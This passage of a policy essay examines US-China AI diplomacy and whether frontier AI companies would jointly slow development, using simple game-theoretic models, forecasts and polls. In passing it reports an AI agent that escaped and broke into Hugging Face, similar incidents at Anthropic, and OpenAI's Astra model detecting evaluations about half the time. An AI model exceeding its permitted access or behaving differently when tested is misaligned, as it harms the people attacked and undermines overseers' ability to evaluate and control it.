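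The companies' attitude matters less if the Chinese government orders them to slow down, and the government's position is mixed. In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He promoted open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A slowdown that kept every country in its current position would probably look like one of those injustices. But Xi also told Trump in November that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

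### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. Later that year Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start regular talks between their governments (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

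After their next summit, in Washington, the White House announced the dialogue on 25 September and China's State Council confirmed it a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

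The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Without such a channel, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could look like a deliberate attack if it hit a Chinese target.

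Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

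None of these agreements concerns the pace of AI development. At the Shenzhen summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Bessent came closest to the subject earlier in November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a useful start, because a joint slowdown would need tests that both governments trusted.

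Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that a joint slowdown would mean giving up that hope.

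### The same expectation in China

Chinese commentators have voiced the same distrust of the United States that Americans voice of China. "No company will actually slow down," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times. He thought that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said that the United States always assumes other countries will treat it as it would treat them.

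Ma had good evidence. Trump had rejected a slowdown, Johnson had ruled out a moratorium, and Google released several frontier models that autumn. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay count against Ma's prediction, but neither obliges the company to pause again, and observers in Beijing would struggle to confirm them.

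Each side has also mistaken individual voices for the other's official position. Stan noticed that the Chinese commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but it came from the newspaper's editorial. An American who believed that attribution would wrongly conclude that Xi had personally rejected a slowdown.

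Anthropic thinks talks with China have the best chance when the American lead is large. That makes some sense, since a government with little hope of winning the race loses less by agreeing to slow it. But Washington would have to widen the lead by restricting chips, and Chinese officials cite those restrictions as proof that the talk of safety is insincere. Anthropic's policy may therefore make a deal more attractive to China but harder for it to trust.

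### How far behind the Chinese developers are

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Amodei said in November that the gap was rarely more than six to twelve months. The Global Times cites Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report* as finding that the performance gap has shrunk to 2.7%. The newspaper also quotes JPMorgan analysts as saying that two Chinese models released over the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were close to the American frontier.

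These figures may all be right. A percentage gap in test scores doesn't convert into months, because a model that scores 95% on a test and one that scores 92.4% may differ greatly on harder tasks that the test doesn't include. All of the estimates suggest that American developers could not expect to stay ahead if they stopped for two years and took no other steps to keep their lead.

China's main handicap is computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier. But some companies get around the export rules. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the Financial Times reported that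 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department's November rules are aimed at this kind of training abroad.

Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. It says they have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If copying explains much of their progress, a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy. *America First*, an essay published soon after the employees' letter, asks whether the United States could slow AI worldwide this way, without a treaty. It points out that people who worry about China overtaking the United States sometimes also claim that China's progress comes from borrowing from American developers.

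A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let L be the American lead in months, s the speed of American progress as a fraction of normal, and f the share of Chinese progress that comes from following American models. If Chinese developers otherwise advance at the normal speed, the lead lasts

L ÷ ((1 − s)(1 − f)) months.

The table shows the result if American companies cut their speed by half.

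| Share of Chinese progress that comes from following | A six-month lead lasts | A twelve-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half | 24 months | 48 months |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

Nobody knows the right value of f. The independent researcher Gavin Leech made a rough estimate after the release of Kimi K3, and *America First* calls its own argument speculation. The essay also acknowledges that Chinese researchers invented several techniques that American companies now use, so f is certainly below 100%. The formula would no longer apply once Chinese developers caught up, because they would have nobody to follow. They would have to find the next advances themselves, with much less computing power, so overtaking would be harder than catching up.

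*America First* suggests that companies could also slow their releases more than their internal work, which would preserve their lead and deprive rivals of models to copy. This would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that builds better AI, because that happens inside the company before any release.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese industry and armed forces adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

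The paper argues against Chinese leadership in AI because of what the Communist Party would do with powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also cites its own Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

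Many who favour a slowdown would accept all this but still dispute the conclusion, because the danger of a Chinese lead has to be weighed against the danger of racing. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of losing control of AI and a 10% chance of a Chinese lead, and that slowing down without China cuts the first to 6% but raises the second to 30%. Slowing down is then better only if losing control would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. If slowing down raised the chance of a Chinese lead only to 14%, it would be better as long as losing control was the worse of the two.

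Anthropic's paper doesn't make this comparison, because American companies don't slow down in either of its scenarios. But it gives a reason to fear a slowdown that uses up the American lead. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Other critics object to calling the competition a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* examines the belief that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins for good. If that were true, each country would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic itself writes that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. On that view, a country could lose a few months and recover.

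Another critical essay, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, lists the dangers Amodei himself expects from AI, including propaganda that governments and corporations use to manipulate people. Any country that led in AI could create several of these dangers. The writer objects that Amodei's fear of China is part of his reason for helping the United States build such systems. Some of those who talked most about winning have also grown more worried about the technology itself. In November 2026, less than two years after his newspaper advertisement, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

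### What outsiders could check today

An American company might accept that China could join a slowdown and still refuse to rely on it without a way to check that China was complying. Embedded evaluators would check compliance at companies that let them in, but Amodei leaves agreements with authoritarian countries, and their verification, to governments. Some checks already exist, though each covers only part of what a rival would need to know.

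| Question | How outsiders can check | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does a country have? | Sales records and export licences, since few companies make such chips | Smuggling, and chips rented abroad |
| Where are its large data centres? | Satellite images and electricity use | Neither shows whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| What is a company training? | Evaluators with employee-like access, like METR's at Anthropic | The company and its government must agree |
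| How capable are its models? | Tests of released models, which anyone can run if the weights are public | Unreleased models stay hidden |

Testing released models is unusually informative about China, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best ones. If new Chinese models stopped improving much, outsiders would see it. However, Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private, and a company could keep training while holding back releases.

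The American lead makes imperfect checks more useful. Suppose the leading Chinese developer is eight months behind and secretly keeps working during a joint pause. It would need at least eight months to catch up, and longer if its progress depends on copying new American models, so the Americans would have that long to notice and restart. An American company that cheated would extend its lead from the first day. China would therefore need stricter checks on American companies than the US would need on Chinese ones. But the only evaluators now inside frontier developers are at American companies, and they report in English to a largely American public. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let them in, and neither government has promised the other any access.

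### Adding a sixth developer

Early in 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's models, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make models at or near the frontier. In the original five-developer example, A slowed unconditionally, B and C each needed two others to slow, D needed three, and E needed four. This version adds F, a Chinese developer that everyone expects never to slow.

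F's refusal alone does not stop the other five from slowing. E needs four others to slow, and A, B, C and D are enough, so if the five expect one another to slow, all five do. But if one of them decides that F must join too, that company will not slow, because it now needs all five others and F never slows. The table shows the largest group that would then keep slowing.

| Who insists on F | Who slows |
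|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, C, D and E |
| E | A, B, C and D |
| D and E | A, B and C |
| C, D and E | A |
| B | A |

If only E, the most cautious company, makes F's participation a condition, the other four still slow down. If three companies make it a condition, A is left alone. F behaves the same way in every row, so the outcome in these cases depends on how many of the five wait for China.

The effect also depends on which companies wait. B waiting alone does as much damage as C, D and E all waiting, because B's absence drives out E, then D, then C, as happened when B went back to racing in the earlier example. A company that others need early can therefore end a slowdown by adding one condition, whereas if E adds the same condition, only E drops out.

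The real companies have rarely said whether they would wait for China. Neither Demis Hassabis's "I think so" nor Anthropic's June statement makes clear whether a Chinese company eight months behind would have to join. Michaël Trazzi's demand covered every major lab in the world, so a company head who accepted it would have made Chinese participation a condition of pausing. Amodei's September plan would let companies in democratic countries go first.

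Whether a slowdown needs China to take part probably depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's six-week delay went ahead without any promise from China and used up only part of the American lead. A company might be able to slow down for six weeks alone, but need its American rivals to join a six-month slowdown and China to join a two-year one.

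## Whether saying that nobody will stop makes it true

The expectation that China would refuse is one version of a broader prediction that nobody will ever pause frontier AI. Unlike a weather forecast, this prediction can affect the outcome, because it reaches the people who would have to stop, and they may act on it.

### How a forecast can bring about its own result

In an assurance problem, the prediction could come true in four steps:

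1. Somebody who seems well informed says that no company will stop.
2. Company heads hear this and lower their expected participation.
3. Those who had been only just confident enough to slow down keep racing.
4. No pause happens, so the speaker seems well informed the next time too.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the head of a company will slow only if she is at least two-thirds sure that her rival will too. She is 70% sure when a respected commentator puts the chance at 10%. If she gives his estimate a weight of only 6% and her own 94%, her confidence drops to 66.4% and she races. If she had started at 90%, she would have raced only if she gave his estimate a weight of about 30% or more.

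As with other public statements, she may react even if she thinks the commentator is wrong, because her rival has probably heard him too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the forecast is accurate but doesn't change the outcome, because the company would have raced anyway. In both games, outsiders see a forecast followed by no pause, so they can't tell from that whether the forecast did any harm.

Company heads are unusual forecasters because they help decide the outcome. When Dario Amodei calls a pause infeasible, his rivals learn that a company they would need has no plan to join. Hopeful forecasts can also reveal a company's plans. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI stopped some of its training later that month. An escaped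 agent seems to have been the immediate cause, but Pachocki probably had a say in the decision, so his forecast may have been partly a statement of intent.

A company could test the claim that nobody will stop by stopping first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests that a leading company halt its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. He disputes the common view that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His plan requires a similar judgement when the company decides whether anyone has followed, but by then it has already stopped and given its rivals something to respond to. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced four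 weeks after his post, differs from his plan because the restart depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety.

### Infeasible or undesirable

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Credible promises from rivals might change the mind of someone who thinks a pause is infeasible, but someone who thinks it undesirable would not want one even if everybody agreed.

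Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included China would answer the first, but even a pause that everyone joined would delay the benefits, and he would still think it unnecessary. Taken literally, his reasons imply that he would refuse to pause whatever others did. But in June his company had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He may distinguish between a short pause at a dangerous moment and a general stop, though he did not say so.

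Amodei also wrote that if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise does not depend on what rivals do, which seems at odds with Anthropic's February policy. There, Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei trusts himself to notice if he is wrong about safety.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz attributes this request to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and presumes that Amodei would not want one even then. Governments would learn from a yes that an agreement was worth negotiating, while campaigners who heard a no would know that they had to argue about the merits of a pause and not about who would join.

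*Request to AGI organizations*, an earlier appeal to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, asked each to publish its position on a pause, including the conditions under which it would support one. Some people have volunteered their own positions. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," wrote the author of *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, who was less certain about a partial pause. In contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause would frighten off investors and that progress might never restart, so firm promises from every developer would alarm this writer more.

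Public arguments often mix up objections to a pause itself with doubts that others would join and comply. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter proposes a mutual pause with China, and an opponent keeps attacking a one-sided pause. The supporter tries to find out what worries the opponent and suggests a response to each possibility. If China might not agree, the two countries could prepare a framework now and use it after a serious accident. If China might cheat, each country could monitor the other's data centres. If the worry is lost benefits, existing models could keep running while the training of new ones slowed. Only the worry about lost benefits would remain if everybody joined the pause and kept to it.

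Many employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not want a pause in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option to slow down at some point. For them, the lack of an immediate pause was not a failure of coordination.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz says Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Alexander therefore wants people to prepare for a world without one, and opposes telling companies and their staff to stop regardless of what others do. Preparing for failure can make failure more likely but may still be sensible. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance and always ends well, while a world without one ends well half the time. The overall chance of a good ending is 55%. If some campaigners switch to preparing for failure, the chance of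 a pause might drop to 8% and the chance of doing well without one rise to 55%, making the overall chance 58.6%. With a small enough gain from the preparations, switching would be a mistake.

### What forecasters expected

*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether any of the three companies would halt every training run above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. About 80 people had answered by late 2024. The table gives the forecast at four points, with the time left counted from the middle of each month.

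| Date | Forecast | Months left | Forecast per month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5% | 14.5 | 0.34% |
| January 2025 | 4% | 11.5 | 0.35% |
| June 2025 | 2.5% | 6.5 | 0.38% |
| October 2025 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The forecast halved between October 2024 and June 2025, but the time remaining also halved, so forecasters had hardly changed their view of how likely a pause was in any given month. They became much more doubtful only in the last months. In January 2025 the average forecast was 6.7% and the median was 4%, according to Metaculus, so a few people thought a pause was much more likely than the rest did.

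None of the three companies announced such a halt before 2026, so the forecasters were right. They probably did not cause this, since few company heads would change their plans because of a forecast by 80 people on a website. But the 0.1% figure does help anyone who wants to call a pause a fantasy.

The question closed more than six months before the Hugging Face attack, and there appears to be no public record of how forecasts on a comparable question changed in July and September 2026. Metaculus had another question that covered those months, on whether the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI before 2027. Forecasters gave this a 22% chance in October 2025. But a company can limit what its models do on their own without slowing the development of better ones.

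A daily forecast of the chance of a pause would have helped show what forecasters thought was the main cause of restraint. A jump when OpenAI admitted its part in the attack would have suggested they thought it was danger, while a jump on the afternoon of 12 September, when Sam Altman agreed with Amodei, would have suggested they thought it was expectations about rivals.

### Four other explanations

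Factors other than expectations about rivals may explain why company heads began to favour restraint in 2026, or why they did so little about it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Timing | Who speaks up | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations about others | Soon after others act, without new evidence of danger | People who already agreed in private | Restraint spreads if others join and fades if they don't |
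| Greater fear of AI | After accidents | People who used to doubt the danger | Companies hold back models they can't show to be safe |
| Share listings | Before a listing, then much less | Companies about to list | Statements, but no expensive delays |
| Rules that burden competitors | When lawmakers seem ready to act | Leading companies, with small ones opposed | Support for rules that cost rivals more |
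| Government refusal | Progress stops when a government says no | Anyone | Companies take only the steps that need no permission |

#### Fear after the Hugging Face attack

When Amodei cited the attack in September, he also disclosed that Anthropic had experienced similar but less serious incidents, partly because it hadn't filtered out all the faulty training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). His fear therefore rested on incidents at his own company as well as at OpenAI.

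The timing fits only in part. Demis Hassabis spoke favourably of a joint pause in January and Anthropic made its conditional statement in June, both before the attack, and Amodei's essay came two months after it. In ChinaTalk's September discussion, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that in mid-August people knew about the attack but the public was far more upset about data centres. Concern grew after new reports showed that the attack had been much worse than people thought. It also spread to people who had distrusted AI safety campaigners, which fits the prediction that fear would win over doubters.

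The companies' later conduct is mixed too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused some training in August, then released its Astra model in September even though the researchers testing it had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time. 80,000 Hours, which campaigns on the risks of AI, blames competition. But OpenAI halted the next version weeks later over safety concerns.

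The effects of fear and expectations are hard to separate because the attack was public. Each company head saw the danger and knew that the others had seen it, and so had more reason to expect them to slow down. An accident that only one company knew about would separate the two effects, since it would raise that company's fear without changing what it expected of its rivals.

#### Share listings

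In September, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. This gave more support to the suspicion that the company talks about danger to impress investors. Infobae also noted that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment at the time was to let others monitor it.

Anthropic announced the six-week delay, its more burdensome step, only after its listing, according to WPXI. If it had only wanted a higher price for the shares it sold in the listing, it would not have needed the delay. But Anthropic may want to sell more shares in future, and its share price rose on the day of the announcement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time.

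Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing to go public, did more than Google and Meta, which have long been public. That fits the explanation that a coming listing encourages restraint, but OpenAI then postponed its offering to work on safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues the opposite from the same listings, that companies competing for dominance before selling shares will be less willing to slow down. A coming listing doesn't explain much if it can explain both restraint and racing.

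Another commercial explanation is that Anthropic lacked the resources to go faster. Jen Zhu Scott, who runs Power Dynamics, said in June that Anthropic was "running out of compute and energy", according to The Executive Brief, a website whose reports deserve caution. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published how much of its computing capacity was idle or went to customers during the six weeks.

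#### Rules that burden competitors

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's proposed law would let established companies write the rules and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker. He thinks only companies that can afford large legal teams could comply. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it.

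The timing supports Le Pogam, since Amodei published his proposal just after an election that had made legislation more likely. The proposal's content supports him less. An established company seeking protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it complied, and Amodei opposed both. His speed limit would also restrict the leaders most, because Anthropic's version applies only to new models that advance the frontier, and a small company a year behind could carry on as before.

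The proposed risk reports are a better target for criticism. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it takes seriously. Large companies could easily do the same with the reports. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, wrote in June that leading companies fear open models because these threaten their profits, and that frightening people about AI could lead governments to allow only "trusted developers". But OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open models the following month.

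Some critics suspected instead that Amodei wanted to avoid regulation. In September The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggested that he might be trying to head off government rules while pressure was building in Congress. By November he was asking for mandatory tests and government power to block models. This weakens the suspicion, because someone trying to avoid regulation would more likely have asked for voluntary standards run by the industry.

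#### Government refusal

According to ChinaTalk, President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay and called the whole thing a conspiracy. What followed fits the explanation well. Some companies went ahead with evaluators, delays and safety teams, which needed nobody's permission, but the joint limits on pace did not go ahead because they depended on government help.

Refusal cannot explain why Google released model after model that autumn, because no official had ordered the releases. It also can't explain why the 2023 letter failed, because the letter proposed government action only as a fallback.

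Refusal may have worked partly by making companies expect less of their rivals. A company that had hoped for a law binding all of them now had to rely on their goodwill, so it had less reason to think they would slow. If Congress required a waiting period, the reaction of companies that had carried on in 2026 would show how much this mattered. Those that accepted it without a fight had probably been waiting for a guarantee about the others, while those that fought it in court had probably never wanted to slow.

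### Whether people underestimate support for slowing AI

The Anthropic employees in the group chat knew that many colleagues shared Jacob Coxon's fears. Other people may not know how many agree with them. Climate researchers have repeatedly found that people underestimate how many others worry about climate change and want action. No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether people also underestimate support for slowing AI.

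Existing polls ask people what they want but don't ask what they think others want. In February 2026 Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and found that they generally favoured safety rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have argued that regulation risks that lead. They may know what voters think and disagree, or they may misjudge voters' views.

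Poll results also depend heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of two-way choices. When the choice was between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was between standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose standards and only 21% chose the ban. Someone who guessed that a fifth of Americans want a ban and someone who guessed three fifths could therefore each be right about one of the questions.

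A good study would therefore show people the exact wording of a poll question, ask them to guess the result, and pay a small amount for the closest guesses. Congressional staff would be useful to ask, along with the general public. If staff guessed that 35% of voters had chosen the ban over no regulation, their guess would be 28 points too low.

Employees of frontier developers matter more for a slowdown. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, published in May 2026, proposes asking them whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. A survey team could also ask them to guess how many colleagues would sign, then tell a random half the true figure and offer everyone the pledge. If each half had 400 people, and 30% of those told the figure signed compared with 20% of the rest, the difference would be more than three times the standard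 error and so unlikely to be due to chance.

Worried employees talk mostly to other worried employees, so they may overestimate support and be discouraged by the true figure. Researchers should compare employees who guessed too low with those who guessed too high. If the first group signed more often after seeing the figure and the second less often, that would show that expectations matter. If neither group changed, most employees either had already made up their minds or did not believe the figure.

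There are too few company heads for an experiment, but a neutral party could ask them Alexander's question. Each would write down whether he would want a pause that included every other developer, and which companies he would insist on including. The neutral party would publish all the answers on the same day, so nobody would have to go first. An executive might still lie, but his employees and investors could hold him to what he had written.
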